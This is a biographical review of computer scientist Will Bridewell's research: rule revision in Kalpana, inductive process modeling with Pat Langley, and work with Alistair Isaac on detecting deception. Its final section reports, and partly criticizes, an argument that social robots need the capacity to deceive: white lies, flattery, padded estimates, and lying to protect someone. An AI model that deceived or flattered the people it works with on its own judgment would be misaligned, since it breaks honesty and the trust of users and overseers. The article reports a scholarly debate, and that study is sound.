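# Will Bridewell: career and research, from scientific discovery by computer to the US Naval Research Laboratory

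## Who is Will Bridewell, and where has he studied and worked?

Will Bridewell is an American computer scientist whose work falls between artificial intelligence and cognitive science, the study of how minds process information. Readers who follow the ethics of AI may know him for arguing, with the philosopher Alistair Isaac, that social robots need some ability to deceive. Cognitive scientists are more likely to know him for ARCADIA, a computer model of the mind that centers on attention, which he designed with Paul Bello. He began his research career working on programs that do part of a scientist's job.

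Researchers call that field computational scientific discovery. They study and build programs that find laws, models or explanations from data and prior knowledge. One early program, KEKADA, analyzed experimental results, suggested further experiments and updated its working hypothesis as the outcomes came in. Much of machine learning aims only at accurate prediction, but a discovery program should also produce output that a scientist can read, check against the rest of the field and argue with.

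A cognitive architecture is a program that fixes the basic structures and processes of a mind, on which researchers build models of particular tasks. The US Office of Naval Research, in its fact sheet *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, defines it as a theory of the whole cognitive system, from perception to action, in the form of a working program. *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) describes a well-known example, Soar, which runs in cycles. On each cycle, an agent takes in percepts, elaborates them with its stored knowledge and applies a single operator, the unit that initiates action. If the agent's preferences don't determine which operator to apply, the architecture opens a "substate" in which the agent simulates the options before picking one. The agent goes through the same cycle for every task, though the knowledge it uses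 differs from task to task.

### Degrees and posts

Bridewell earned three bachelor's degrees, in computer science, mathematics and psychology, from Northern Kentucky University in 1998. At the University of Pittsburgh, he earned a master's degree in computer science in 2002 and a doctorate in 2004. These dates come from the front matter of his doctoral thesis, *Science as an Anomaly-Driven Enterprise*, which he defended on September 17, 2004. Bruce Buchanan and Milos Hauskrecht advised him, and Kevin Ashley and Greg Cooper were the other members of his committee. His 2017 author's note also lists computer science as the subject of both graduate degrees.

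After Pittsburgh he went to California. Academic Tree's *Will Bridewell, Ph.D*, an entry in a user-edited genealogy of researchers, lists him as a research scientist with Pat Langley at Stanford University from 2004 to 2009. The end date is somewhat uncertain, because the same entry lists joint papers with Langley as late as 2012. Bridewell's own GitHub profile, wbridewell, also lists the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise as an employer, and mentions consulting work for Arizona State University and the company i2k Connect. It gives no dates for any of these.

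It is also unclear when he joined the US Naval Research Laboratory. He and Bello were publishing together on attention by 2016, and the author's note to their winter 2017 article called him a computer scientist at the laboratory and co-director of the ARCADIA research program. The laboratory last appears as his affiliation in *The Technology of Outrage*, an essay on bias in AI that he, Bello and Bringsjord posted in September 2024. The wbridewell profile lists the laboratory with Pittsburgh and Stanford as places where he has worked "over the years" and names no current post. He may have left, or he may have been summarizing his career. No staff page, CV or later paper has turned up that shows his present post.

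### The thesis and its program, Kalpana

In the preface to his thesis, Bridewell traces its subject to the first experiment he ran as a psychology undergraduate. All but one of the data points fell neatly along a line. He spent days staring at the exception, and it struck him that science had no definitive method for explaining such a result or explaining it away.

Bridewell took from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn the idea that discovery starts when scientists notice an anomaly. He defined an anomaly narrowly, as one observation, or a group of similar ones, that contradicts a specific theory. Such an anomaly helps the investigator because it shows where the theory is wrong and narrows the search for a remedy. In his example, physicians assumed that typhus spread by direct contact, as other contagious diseases did, until Charles Nicolle noticed that patients stopped infecting anyone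 once the hospital had bathed them and dressed them in its uniform. The bath and change of clothes had removed the lice that carried the disease.

Bridewell set three tests for an acceptable revision to a theory. Rehabilitation requires that the revision remove the contradiction that prompted it. Monotonicity requires that it create no new anomalies among observations that the theory already handled. Defensibility requires a justification that makes sense within the field. If Nicolle had conjectured instead that the hospital's workers were naturally immune to typhus, he would have removed the contradiction and created no new anomalies. But the conjecture would have failed on defensibility, because nothing explains why immune people should cluster inside a hospital.

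A program can apply the first two tests mechanically. The third is harder, and work by Michael Pazzani and colleagues had shown why it matters. Their rule-learning program produced a rule that classed certain patients as normal, rather than having Alzheimer's disease, partly *because* they did not know the date or the name of a nearby street. Medical experts had trouble accepting such rules, even when they fit the data well.

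Kalpana, named after a Sanskrit word for inventing or fashioning, was Bridewell's attempt to handle all three. It works on theories written as IF–THEN rules, in which a more specific rule overrides the general rule it extends, so it can correct a faulty rule by adding an exception. He chose the task of recognizing "respiratory syndrome", a broad class of lower respiratory disease. A sudden rise in cases could reveal an outbreak, or an anthrax attack, before doctors had diagnosed the cause. His data came from 282 emergency department reports, half of them on respiratory cases. John Dowling, an infectious disease expert, chose 65 attributes to record for each patient, and three physicians decided by majority who had the syndrome.

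The simplest starting theory had five rules, each of which made a diagnosis from a single sign: cough, wheezing, sputum, dyspnea (difficulty breathing) or an x-ray positive for pneumonia. Case 6 contradicted the theory because the patient had dyspnea, but the physicians had judged respiratory syndrome absent. Kalpana first reverses the conclusion of the failed rule: IF dyspnea is present, THEN respiratory syndrome is absent. This corrects case 6 but misclassifies patients with dyspnea who do have the syndrome, so it fails the monotonicity test. The program then looks for a feature that is present in case 6 but absent in all the patients the theory had correctly classed as having the syndrome. It finds acute coronary syndrome, a heart condition, and adds it to the exception: IF acute coronary syndrome is present and dyspnea is present, THEN respiratory syndrome is absent.

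Dowling accepted the rule, writing, "Acute coronary syndrome explains dyspnea." His comment shows what defensibility adds. The rule only describes a pattern in the data, but a physician can interpret it causally. The heart problem explains the breathlessness, so the breathlessness is no longer evidence of lung disease.

Kalpana also proposed an exception to the cough rule for case 6 and three other anomalies. A patient with cough and dyspnea would not have the syndrome if blood oxygen was not low and the x-ray showed neither pneumonia nor overinflated lungs. This exception also passed both mechanical tests, but Dowling rejected it because such a patient could still have a lesion or a foreign body in the airways.

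### What the experiments found

Kalpana finds its revisions using two of John Stuart Mill's principles of induction. The method of difference looks for what separates an anomaly from cases that the theory gets right, and the method of agreement looks for what several anomalies have in common. Bridewell applied each method to four groupings of the data, eight in all. He hypothesized that comparisons centered on the anomaly would find acceptable revisions that standard learning methods miss.

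He ran the program on 190 cases with three starting theories: the five-rule one and two more detailed sets of rules. It produced 182 distinct revisions, of which Dowling judged 49 acceptable. The crude five-rule theory had the highest proportion of acceptable revisions, 15 out of 26. The detailed ones had 22 out of 89 and 12 out of 67.

These totals alone do not test the hypothesis, because one of the eight groupings closely imitates ordinary practice. It compares the anomaly only with cases that the same faulty rule classified correctly, which is roughly what a decision-tree learner examines when it splits a branch. Bridewell treated this grouping as his baseline, and it yielded 126 of the 182 revisions and 37 of the 49 acceptable ones. The other seven groupings together added 12 acceptable revisions and 44 that Dowling rejected. Even the 12 may overstate the benefit of the new approach,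 since a second grouping also represented a standard way of learning. Bridewell wrote that the results "weakly support" his claim, and a stronger conclusion would be hard to justify.

The method of agreement gave a more promising result. When Kalpana compared anomalies that the same rule had misclassified, Dowling accepted all the resulting revisions, but there were only six, so the result is only preliminary. Bridewell's explanation is that a feature shared by several anomalies is less likely to be a coincidence than one that distinguishes a single patient.

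Bridewell also tested the accuracy of revised theories, which an expert's approval does not guarantee. He began with artificial data, pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100 that a true theory sorts into low, mid or high by their average. A flawed theory that used only the first number misclassified about 42% of cases. Adding two highly defensible rules cut the error rate to about 24%, and adding moderately defensible rules as well cut it to about 17%. When he added rules of low defensibility instead of the moderate ones, the error rate rose from 24% to about 31%. But in this setting "defensible" meant "probably correct", and he admitted that the outcome was theoretically evident.

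In a more instructive variation on this test, he added a third number that had no bearing on the answer, and gave the theory rules that relied on it. Errors still fell, from about 43 to 35 in 100, so anyone who judged revisions by accuracy alone would have kept the useless rules. Those rules all predicted "mid", which happened to be the most common class.

The results on the medical data were less clear. Bridewell tested the two detailed theories on 92 cases that he had held back. Dowling had picked these theories as the most plausible of seven that a rule-learning program produced. The table gives the number of anomalies among the 92 cases.

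| Revisions added | First detailed theory | Second detailed theory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 |
| Defensible only | 11 | 13 |
| Indefensible only | 21 | 13 |
| All | 14 | 9 |

With the first theory, the revisions that Dowling approved as defensible removed a net eight anomalies, and those he rejected did harm. With the second, the rejected revisions helped as much as the approved ones, and applying both sets gave the best score, so accepting only defensible revisions would have reduced accuracy. The defensible revisions were safer for both theories, introducing one new anomaly in total, compared with six from the indefensible ones. The sample was too small for significance tests, and Bridewell left it to the user to decide when to give up understandability for accuracy.

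The last experiment tested whether a program could predict Dowling's verdicts. In *The Web of Belief*, the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian list the virtues of a good hypothesis, and Bridewell built measures of three of them: conservatism (respect for prior beliefs), modesty (use of familiar terms) and simplicity. Each measure had a syntactic version, which Kalpana computes from the rules alone, and a semantic version, which draws on a two-hour interview with Dowling.

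The coronary exception shows how the syntactic score works. It contradicts one of the theory's five rules, so its conservatism is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Its modesty is 0 because acute coronary syndrome appears nowhere in the theory. Its simplicity is √(1/φ), where φ is the number of added conditions. The exception adds one condition, so its simplicity is 1. The average of the three is 0.6, the highest syntactic score of the 12 revisions in that demonstration. The zero for modesty is awkward because the unfamiliar term is what made the revision persuasive to a physician.

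Across 158 revisions, syntactic modesty (r = 0.32) and semantic conservatism (r = 0.29) correlated moderately with Dowling's judgments. Semantic conservatism penalizes a revision for using a sign against its usual meaning, such as treating chills as evidence that a patient does *not* have respiratory syndrome. Even syntactic modesty accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the judgments. The combined semantic score had a correlation of 0.14, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and the combined syntactic score 0.06. Bridewell concluded that semantic measures did better "to a slight degree". Because Dowling chose the attributes, supplied the knowledge behind the semantic measures and then judged the revisions, the experiment cannot separate what is defensible in medicine from what one physician found convincing.

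Bridewell acknowledged other limits. Physicians often disagree about the same report. To keep the rules simple, he had also merged "absent" with "not mentioned", so a patient with a clear x-ray got the same entry as a patient who had never been x-rayed. He offered the findings as guidelines for future research. Twenty years later, he and colleagues still cited the thesis for the idea that a learning program can rule out models whose predictions violate well-established causal relations.

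### Ties to Pittsburgh

Two of Bridewell's thesis examiners reappear in his later career. One is Kevin Ashley, who holds a law degree as well as a doctorate and works on artificial intelligence and law. The thesis had already drawn a little on that field. One precedent for its semantic measure of conservatism was a proposal by a legal scholar named Lawlor to label each fact in a case by the side it favors. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, the fact that a product is easy to reverse-engineer should count only for the defendant. Academic Tree lists a 2010 article by Ashley and Bridewell in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* on automating the analysis and retrieval of electronically stored information in legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which the parties must hand over relevant documents to each other.

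Bruce Buchanan, the senior of Bridewell's two advisers, had co-edited the standard book on MYCIN, a rule-based medical program from Stanford. Kalpana's IF–THEN rules belong to the same tradition. Buchanan was still commenting on Bridewell's work in 2017, when Bello and Bridewell thanked him for his help with their article on agency. He also co-founded i2k Connect, where Bridewell has worked as a consultant.

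## What did he and Pat Langley contribute to scientific discovery by computer?

Pat Langley directs the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise in Palo Alto. He has worked on AI and cognitive science for more than 40 years, according to the notice for his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. His early program Bacon rediscovered Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law by searching for combinations of measured quantities whose value stays constant.

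Laws of this kind describe data without explaining it. Kepler's third law relates the time a planet takes to circle the sun to its distance from the sun, but doesn't explain why they are related. Bridewell and Langley (2010), in *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery*, make the same point about the Lotka–Volterra equations, the classic model of predators and prey. As formulas, the equations only describe how two quantities change. They begin to explain the change once a scientist identifies one term as growth, another as predation and a third as death.

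In *Inducing Process Models from Continuous Data*, Langley, Sánchez and colleagues (2002) challenged machine learning researchers to write programs that build such labeled models. Bridewell, then still a doctoral student at Pittsburgh, did not originate the idea. Some of the best-fitting models from the first programs made no scientific sense, and he worked mainly on this problem after joining Langley at Stanford in 2004.

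### How a program builds a process model

Inductive process modeling starts with measurements over time, such as repeated counts of rabbits and foxes, and a list of the entities involved. The scientist also supplies a library of generic processes. Each process has roles to fill, such as predator and prey, equations for its effects, and a permitted range for every unknown number.

The small example library below is adapted from one in *Two Kinds of Knowledge*. R is the number of rabbits and F is the number of foxes.

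| Generic process | Effect on rabbits | Effect on foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | + gR | none |
| Logistic growth | + gR(1 − cR) | none |
| Simple predation | − aRF | + eaRF |
| Saturating predation | − aRF/(1 + haR) | + eaRF/(1 + haR) |
| Death | none | − mF |

The parameter g is the rabbits' growth rate, and c measures how much crowding slows it. The foxes' attack rate is a, and h is the time a fox spends on each catch, which limits how many rabbits it can eat. The number of new foxes per rabbit eaten is e, and m is the foxes' death rate.

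Suppose that a model needs one form of growth, one form of predation and the death process. Two forms of growth and two of predation then give four candidate models. The program assigns the rabbits to the role of prey and the foxes to that of predator. For each candidate, it adds up the effects on each species to get a pair of differential equations, which give the rate at which each population is changing at any moment. Exponential growth, simple predation and death produce the Lotka–Volterra equations:

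dR/dt = gR − aRF

dF/dt = eaRF − mF

The program still has to find the parameters. It tries a set of values, simulates both populations from their starting sizes and measures how far the simulated curves are from the real counts. Then it adjusts the values to reduce the difference. Suppose it arrives at g = 2.5, a = 0.1, e = 0.3 and m = 1.2, the values in Bridewell and Langley's own example. With 50 rabbits and 20 foxes, growth adds rabbits at a rate of 125 per unit of time and predation removes them at a rate of 100, a net increase of 25 per unit of time. Foxes are added at a rate of 30 and lost at a rate of 24, a net increase of 6. With 40 rabbits and 25 foxes, gains and losses cancel and neither population changes.

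After doing the same for the other three candidates, the program ranks all four by their error, such as the average squared difference between simulation and data. An ecologist can then dispute individual processes in the best-ranked model. If she replaces simple predation with saturating predation, both equations change. Lagramge, an earlier program by the Slovenian computer scientist Ljupčo Todorovski, added terms to equations one by one. It could therefore produce a model in which eating rabbits increases the fox population without reducing the rabbit population.

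The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had doubted that any such procedure was possible. She rejected what she called the "vending machine view" of theories, in which a scientist feeds in the right inputs and a finished model drops out. In her account, theory guides the people who build models but does not generate the models. Bridewell and Langley replied that programs can generate them, and pointed to earlier software that assembled models from a library of physical processes. Their reply holds for theory already divided into a library of parts, but Cartwright could still answer that much of the creative work is in making the library.

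### Models that fit but make no sense

Real libraries yield far more than four candidate models. IPM, the Stanford group's program, therefore starts with models that have few processes, keeps those that score best, adds a process to each, and repeats until the scores stop improving. This saves a lot of computing but can miss good models. In a nonlinear system, one extra process can change the predictions dramatically, so the search may discard a poor model that needed only one more process to become excellent.

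Langley's group applied the approach to aquatic ecosystems, biochemistry and the batteries of the International Space Station. Bridewell, Langley, Todorovski and Sašo Džeroski gave a full account of it in "Inductive process modeling", a 2008 article in *Machine Learning*. One of its cases was the water level in Denmark's Ringkøbing Fjord, an estuary that exchanges water with the sea through gates. The data were roughly a year of hourly readings, which included the fjord's water level, the level of the open sea, the inflow of fresh water, the wind and the number of open gate segments.

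The researchers gave IPM part of a model and 16 generic processes to account for the wind and the gates. Each process could be included or left out, so there were 2¹⁶ (more than 65,000) possible structures, and evaluating them all would have taken several days. They then specified that certain wind processes excluded others, which left 1,280 structures.

Such a cut could have removed the best models, so they compared IPM's best result with the one reported for Lagramge, which had searched a larger space of equations. The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.052 for IPM's model and 0.059 for Lagramge's. Their r² scores, which measure the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, were 0.421 for IPM and 0.434 for Lagramge. Bridewell and Langley reasonably call the difference minimal, though the comparison is rough because IPM had trained on half the data and Lagramge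 on all of it. Neither model accounted for even half the variation, so the study is better evidence that a few rules can greatly reduce searching than that IPM modeled the fjord well.

In *Inducing Hierarchical Process Models in Dynamic Domains* (2005), Todorovski, Bridewell and colleagues had already built rules like these into the library. Their program, HIPM, organizes generic processes in a hierarchy that groups several forms of predation, for instance, under the type "predation". The hierarchy specifies which processes every model must contain, which depend on others and which exclude each other.

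Their first test used artificial data from a known model with four entities and nine processes. HIPM cut the search at least sevenfold compared with IPM and made better predictions on new data. In most trials it recovered the original model exactly, and in the rest it was wrong about only one process. In two tests on real data, HIPM also cut the search, by a factor of 7 to 19. Its accuracy, measured by r², was 0.06 to 0.16 higher than IPM's for plankton in the Ross Sea, off Antarctica, but more than 0.2 lower every time for a microscopic predator and its prey.

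The researchers looked more closely at the second case and found that none of IPM's better-fitting models was plausible. Each one either combined processes that exclude each other or left out a necessary one. Bridewell and Langley suspected that the library was at fault, and later studies of the same data suggested that its permitted parameter ranges were too narrow. IPM had fit the data despite the faulty library by combining processes in nonsensical ways, whereas HIPM's poor scores revealed the fault. Anyone choosing by fit alone would have picked the wrong models and left the library uncorrected.

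### The second kind of knowledge

From such cases, Bridewell and Langley concluded in *Two Kinds of Knowledge* that a discovery program needs to know how processes may combine as well as which processes exist. Scientists use this second kind of knowledge all the time but seldom write it down. The 2010 paper introduced SC-IPM, a program in which users state it as separate constraints of four types:

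- **Necessary:** the model must contain a given process, such as the death of predators.
- **Always together:** the model contains all of a group of processes or none of them. If a shortage of nutrients limits the growth of plankton, the plankton must also absorb nutrients.
- **At most one:** two species cannot be both partners and parasites, for example.
- **Exactly one:** the model must choose a single option from a group, such as one form of growth for each plant species.

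SC-IPM treats each possible process as a statement that is true if the model includes it and false if it does not. The constraints then become one logical formula. Suppose there are five processes, and the constraints require the first, forbid the second, leave the third free, and require at least one of the fourth and fifth. Only six of the 32 possible combinations satisfy the formula. A standard logic-solving program finds valid combinations, and SC-IPM starts from a minimal one and adds free processes one at a time. Ruling out a structure this way takes little time, whereas fitting and simulating models takes over 99% of the program's computing time.

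Bridewell had met the same difficulty in his thesis, where a medical expert rejected many of Kalpana's revisions that had passed its mechanical tests. That expert judged the results afterward, while an expert using SC-IPM states objections in advance, as constraints. This saves work, but if the real system violates a constraint, the program will never propose the right model. A constraint based on settled knowledge, such as the fact that predators must die, is much safer than one based on a field's current opinion.

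The experiments in the 2010 paper come from the fjord study and from HIPM, which Bridewell and Langley treat as a prototype of SC-IPM. These experiments support the use of constraints in general but do not test SC-IPM directly. Bridewell and Langley also argue that human scientists rely on the same two kinds of knowledge, though scientists search far fewer models. They point out that oceanographers write about entities and processes in their papers, but they report no experiment on how scientists build models.

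### Learning the constraints from earlier searches

Constraints are hard to write because they must rule out enough candidate models to shorten the search without excluding the correct one. In *Learning Declarative Bias*, Bridewell and Todorovski (2007) tried to learn them from records of earlier searches, including the failed models that a modeling program normally discards.

They ran HIPM without constraints on three sets of measurements of the same two microscopic species. It tried every structure with up to five processes, 9,402 in all. They labeled each resulting model accurate or inaccurate using a cutoff on its r², and a second program, Aleph, searched for logical rules that distinguished the two groups. A very high cutoff produced rules that shrank the search more than thirtyfold but discarded most of the 50 best models. For the first data set they chose a cutoff of 0.408, which kept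 most of those 50.

Bridewell and Todorovski then applied the rules learned from each data set to the other two. The rules shrank the search by a factor of 9 to 16 and kept at least nine of the ten best models in every case but one, where the strictest rules lost four. Without the rules, the median r² of the candidate models was close to 0 for all three data sets. Rules from the first data set raised it to 0.89 on that set, and to 0.63 and 0.26 on the others.

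Eight rules emerged from all three data sets. Three of them identify as inaccurate any model in which the prey do not grow, the predators do not die off or the species do not interact. Ecologists have known this since Lotka and Volterra, but Aleph found the three rules without being given that knowledge. The other five rules pick out particular combinations of growth and predation, and Bridewell and Todorovski offered them to ecologists as new hypotheses.

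Since all the data concerned one pair of species, the experiment did not show that the rules would apply to a different ecosystem. The method also needed a complete search before it could shorten later ones, so it is useful only when a scientist has several related problems to solve. In *Discovering Constraints for Inductive Process Modeling*, Todorovski, Bridewell and Langley (2012) returned to the idea and ranked models by their error. On artificial data, their method recovered constraints that they already knew to be correct. On natural data, constraints from one modeling problem considerably reduced the search on another in the same domain and kept the most accurate models.

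Learned constraints were especially useful when the group extended its models to cover change across space. Park, Bridewell and Langley (2010), in *Integrated Systems for Inducing Spatio-Temporal Process Models*, modeled plankton and nitrate at different depths in a column of water. (Bridewell was by then affiliated with Langley's institute and Stanford's Center for Biomedical Informatics Research.) Such models need partial differential equations, which are slow to solve, and a search of 672 structures took an average of 15.35 hours of processor time. An improved version first fitted simpler, time-only models at three depths and learned constraints from them. These constraints left only 128 structures for the slower search, and the average total time fell to 4.73 hours.

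Both versions identified the correct structure in every trial. But the data came from a simulation, and the 672 candidates included the correct structure, which nobody can guarantee when modeling a real ocean. The programs also handled only one spatial dimension, because the computation needed to solve the equations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Limits and later replies

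A program that only combines processes from a library cannot find one that its makers left out. Langley and Arvay (2017) addressed this limitation in *Flexible Model Induction through Heuristic Process Discovery*. When the available processes cannot produce an acceptable model, their program FPM makes new generic ones by combining algebraic expressions for how fast a process might run with general concepts such as predation. People still supply the expressions and concepts, but they no longer have to anticipate every pairing.

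The older programs simulate the whole model again every time they try new parameter values, which is a more basic cause of their long computing times than the number of candidates. In *Heuristic Induction of Rate-Based Process Models* (2015), Langley and Arvay criticized this practice, including in Langley's own earlier work. They instead assumed that each process has a rate, given by an algebraic expression, and that its effects are proportional to that rate. A program can then compare the rates with the changes in the data, without repeated simulations. The method needs good measurements, because sparse or noisy data give poor estimates of how fast quantities are changing.

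Neither reply covers what a scientist should do when several models fit about equally well, which happens easily. The data narrowed the choice, but under the rules from 2007, models of the same two species still counted as accurate with either exponential or logistic growth, and with any of three forms of predation.

Extra processes can also improve a model's fit merely by matching noise. In *Reducing Overfitting in Process Model Induction*, Bridewell, Asadi and colleagues (2005) built models from different samples of the data and used them to guide a final search. This search returned a single model that a scientist could still interpret, whereas other methods average the models into something more accurate but hard to read. In their experiments, the method reduced error and made unnecessary processes less likely.

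Some of the later work came from Slovenia, where Todorovski is based. He and Džeroski supervised the thesis *Process-Based Models of Dynamical Systems* (Čerepnalkoski, 2013), which presented a successor program, ProBMoT. In a doctoral thesis on biological systems, Jovan Tanevski criticized earlier process modeling for making too little use of knowledge when choosing among models. He added criteria specific to each field, so that a biologist can judge models by more than how closely they fit the data. He also extended the method from deterministic equations to models that include chance.

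### Beside newer discovery systems

Langley's *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024) places process models last among six kinds of scientific knowledge, after taxonomies, qualitative laws, numeric laws, structural models and causal models. Finding equations has always been the busiest part of the field. Newer equation-finding programs use statistical regression or neural networks, and some produce equations that scientists can read. But a readable equation can still lack a named process behind each term, which Bridewell and Langley wanted from a model.

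Process modeling suits fields such as ecology, where data are scarce and expensive but much is known about mechanisms. By contrast, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, is a neural network trained on a large number of known sequences and structures. The robot scientist Adam designed and ran its own experiments on yeast and used the results to revise its causal model, whereas IPM and its successors work only with the data they are given.

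Langley wants future systems to combine these abilities, revise their theories as evidence arrives and work alongside scientists. He cites a 2006 program by Bridewell and others as one of the few examples of such collaboration. He argues that it works best when models consist of separate, readable parts, because scientists can then mark the parts they want the program to reconsider. His survey appeared in early 2024, before the most recent AI research agents, and no direct comparison between those agents and a process modeler has been found.

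## Why did he and Alistair Isaac argue that robots need to deceive?

While he was still publishing with Langley, Bridewell began working on a second problem, how a computer could tell that someone is deceiving it. He worked on it with Alistair Isaac, a philosopher who was a lecturer at Edinburgh when their chapter on deceptive robots appeared in 2017. According to his University of Edinburgh staff profile, Isaac took his doctorate at Stanford in 2010. Bridewell was also at Stanford then, so they may well have met there. Their earliest known joint paper dates from November 2011, when Isaac was at the University of Michigan.

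### Telling a lie from an honest mistake

*Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) is about machines as the victims of deception. A program that accepts everything it is told as true is easy to manipulate, and Bridewell and Isaac thought that most if not all designs for intelligent systems had this weakness. In their example, a patient in an emergency room complains of a terrible headache, says he is allergic to Tylenol and adds that Vicodin helped last time. But Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, and Vicodin combines acetaminophen with a narcotic, so anyone allergic to Tylenol should also react to Vicodin.

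In their design, a program in the physician's position at first trusts the patient and adds each of his statements to its own beliefs. Once it derives the contradiction, it checks whether the patient could have an ulterior motive. He could, because Vicodin intoxicates as well as relieving pain. The program then becomes skeptical and moves the patient's statements to a separate store for what the patient wants the physician to believe. It keeps the goal of treating the patient, which came from the physician's role rather than the patient's statements, and plans to recommend rehabilitation.

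Bridewell and Isaac then changed the drugs to Advil and Motrin, which are both ibuprofen. The patient contradicts himself in the same way, but neither drug is a narcotic. Because the program finds no ulterior motive, it can conclude that he has misremembered a reaction or mixed up the names.

So the program's judgment depends heavily on whether it can find a motive, which is risky. A patient in real pain who doesn't know what Vicodin contains could say the same things as the addict, and the program would flag him as a possible deceiver. Bridewell and Isaac acknowledged that it is difficult in practice to distinguish false belief from deception.

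Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, set out the representation more fully and named it FIDE, the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities. An example that Bridewell later gave in an interview shows how it works. A buyer notices that a used car has high mileage, and the salesperson assures her that high mileage means the car will last a long time. Let P stand for "high mileage is a bad sign", B for "believes" and G for "has the goal that". The buyer's own belief is (B Buyer P). She can interpret what she has heard in at least two ways:

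- **Honest mistake:** (B Buyer (B Seller not(P))). The buyer believes that the seller believes what he said.
- **Lie:** (B Buyer (B Seller P)) and (B Buyer (G Seller (B Buyer not(P)))). The buyer believes that the seller knows better and wants her to believe something false.

FIDE assumes by default that other people share the system's beliefs. The buyer's model of the seller therefore contains P unless she has a reason to block it. To represent an honest mistake, she adds not(P) to that model. If she thinks the seller doesn't know, she adds ig(P), for ignorance of P.

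The last ingredient is a rule that the philosopher Paul Grice identified in ordinary conversation: say only what you believe to be true. In FIDE, every speaker is assumed to hold this rule as a standing norm by default, but other goals can override it. A goal that overrides it, such as selling the car, is an ulterior motive. The goal need not be secret, and the speaker can pursue it without saying anything false.

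Many philosophers define lying by the intent to deceive the listener, but others object that a person can lie to fool an eavesdropper. A definition based on an ulterior motive covers both cases, so Isaac and Bridewell preferred it. It also gave them a way to classify misleading speech. Suppose the buyer thinks the car's wheels are worn and the seller tells her they are in great condition. The table shows how she should classify his statement.

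| What the buyer thinks the seller believes | He has an ulterior motive | He has none |
|---|---|---|
| The wheels are worn | Lying | Misspeaking |
| He has no idea | Bullshitting | Ignorance |
| The wheels are in great condition | Paltering | False belief |

Paltering means misleading someone with a truth, as when the seller praises the wheels to draw attention away from a bad engine. Isaac and Bridewell also discuss pandering, in which speakers say whatever they think the listener wants to hear. If a politician at a rally in Detroit says that Michigan has beautiful trees because he thinks the audience wants to hear it, he may be pandering even if he loves the trees.

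The categories matter because they call for different responses. The buyer can correct a seller who is mistaken, but correcting a bullshitter is useless because he doesn't care what is true. If the seller is paltering, she should ask about the engine. If she has already decided to walk away, she only needs to know that he has an ulterior motive.

FIDE represents beliefs and goals at a single moment and has no procedure for inferring which ones a speaker has. Isaac and Bridewell offered a rough six-step method for this, which they admitted was far from a "well defined computational procedure". In 2011 they had hoped to connect their design to AbRA, a program by Bridewell and Langley that reasons from observations to likely explanations. Neither paper reports a working lie detector or a test on real conversations. The argument that a listener must represent nested beliefs and motives is persuasive,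 but it rests on examples the two men wrote themselves.

### The argument of the 2017 chapter

"White Lies on Silver Tongues: Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, turned from robots that recognize deception to robots that practice it. Gizmodo, which interviewed both men in October 2017, misquoted the title as "White Lies and Silver Tongues".

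The main argument is short:

1. Deception is a normal and often helpful part of human communication.
2. Robots that work closely with people must communicate as people do.
3. Therefore, such robots need the capacity to deceive.

Defending the claim that deception often helps, Isaac told Gizmodo that "deception" is a loaded word that people usually reserve for acts they already condemn. He used it neutrally, for any act intended to misdirect someone or produce a false belief. By that standard, a man deceives his colleague when he feigns interest in her favorite team or praises a haircut he doesn't like. Isaac said the interest people show in each other is what matters in such exchanges.

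Bridewell's examples involved more calculated deception. An employee who wants a promotion may go along with a supervisor's plan despite disagreeing with it. An engineer may triple the time estimate for a complex task, a habit named after Scotty in *Star Trek*. The padding makes the engineer look brilliant if the work finishes early, but it also keeps the supervisor from making plans that a small setback would ruin.

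Bridewell pointed to efforts to build robot guides, nurses and teammates as a reason robots need to communicate as people do. These robots will have to read human emotions and display emotions themselves, because people convey information that way. Nobody knows whether a robot can have emotions, so he considered it safe to say that any robot that signals humanlike emotions is deceptive. Isaac added that people will see robots as more like themselves if the robots can give compliments and go along with the boss for the team's sake. He thought this would be good for teams of people and robots.

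This is the weaker part of the argument. According to the chapter's abstract, robots can be integrated into society *only if* they take part in a "market of constructive deceit". That is a prediction about how people will react to robots, and neither man offered Gizmodo any evidence for it beyond the way people treat each other. People might be content with a robot nurse that is kind and tactful but never flatters anyone.

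Bridewell and Isaac also argue in the abstract that malevolent people could manipulate a robot that cannot detect deception. That seems right, but it supports only building robots that recognize lies. The same mental abilities would let a robot tell lies, and whether anyone should allow that is a separate question.

Bridewell and Isaac also argued that honesty does not guarantee good behavior. Isaac imagined a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best stay silent, but a lie could send the murderer the wrong way. A robot able to lie would therefore better satisfy Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. Bridewell's example was Ash, the android in *Alien*, which treats the crew as expendable and withholds the truth about the mission without lying to them about it. He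 concluded that "truthfulness and morality need not be aligned."

### What a deceptive robot needs

Bridewell told Gizmodo that a robot needs three capacities to deceive or to recognize deception. It needs a theory of mind, to represent what other people believe and want. It must also be able to represent ulterior motives, and the standing norms that those motives override, such as "be truthful" and "be polite". He returned to standing norms in his work with Bello on agents that can choose to break a norm.

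In a two-part blog post of March 2018, *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac explained how norms and motives fit together. Norms often conflict, so a speaker ranks them and tries to satisfy as many as possible. In their example, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair says that he is the best. Will then auditions for *American Idol*, and the judges laugh at him. If Alistair otherwise has good taste in music, Will should infer that his friend ranked politeness above truthfulness.

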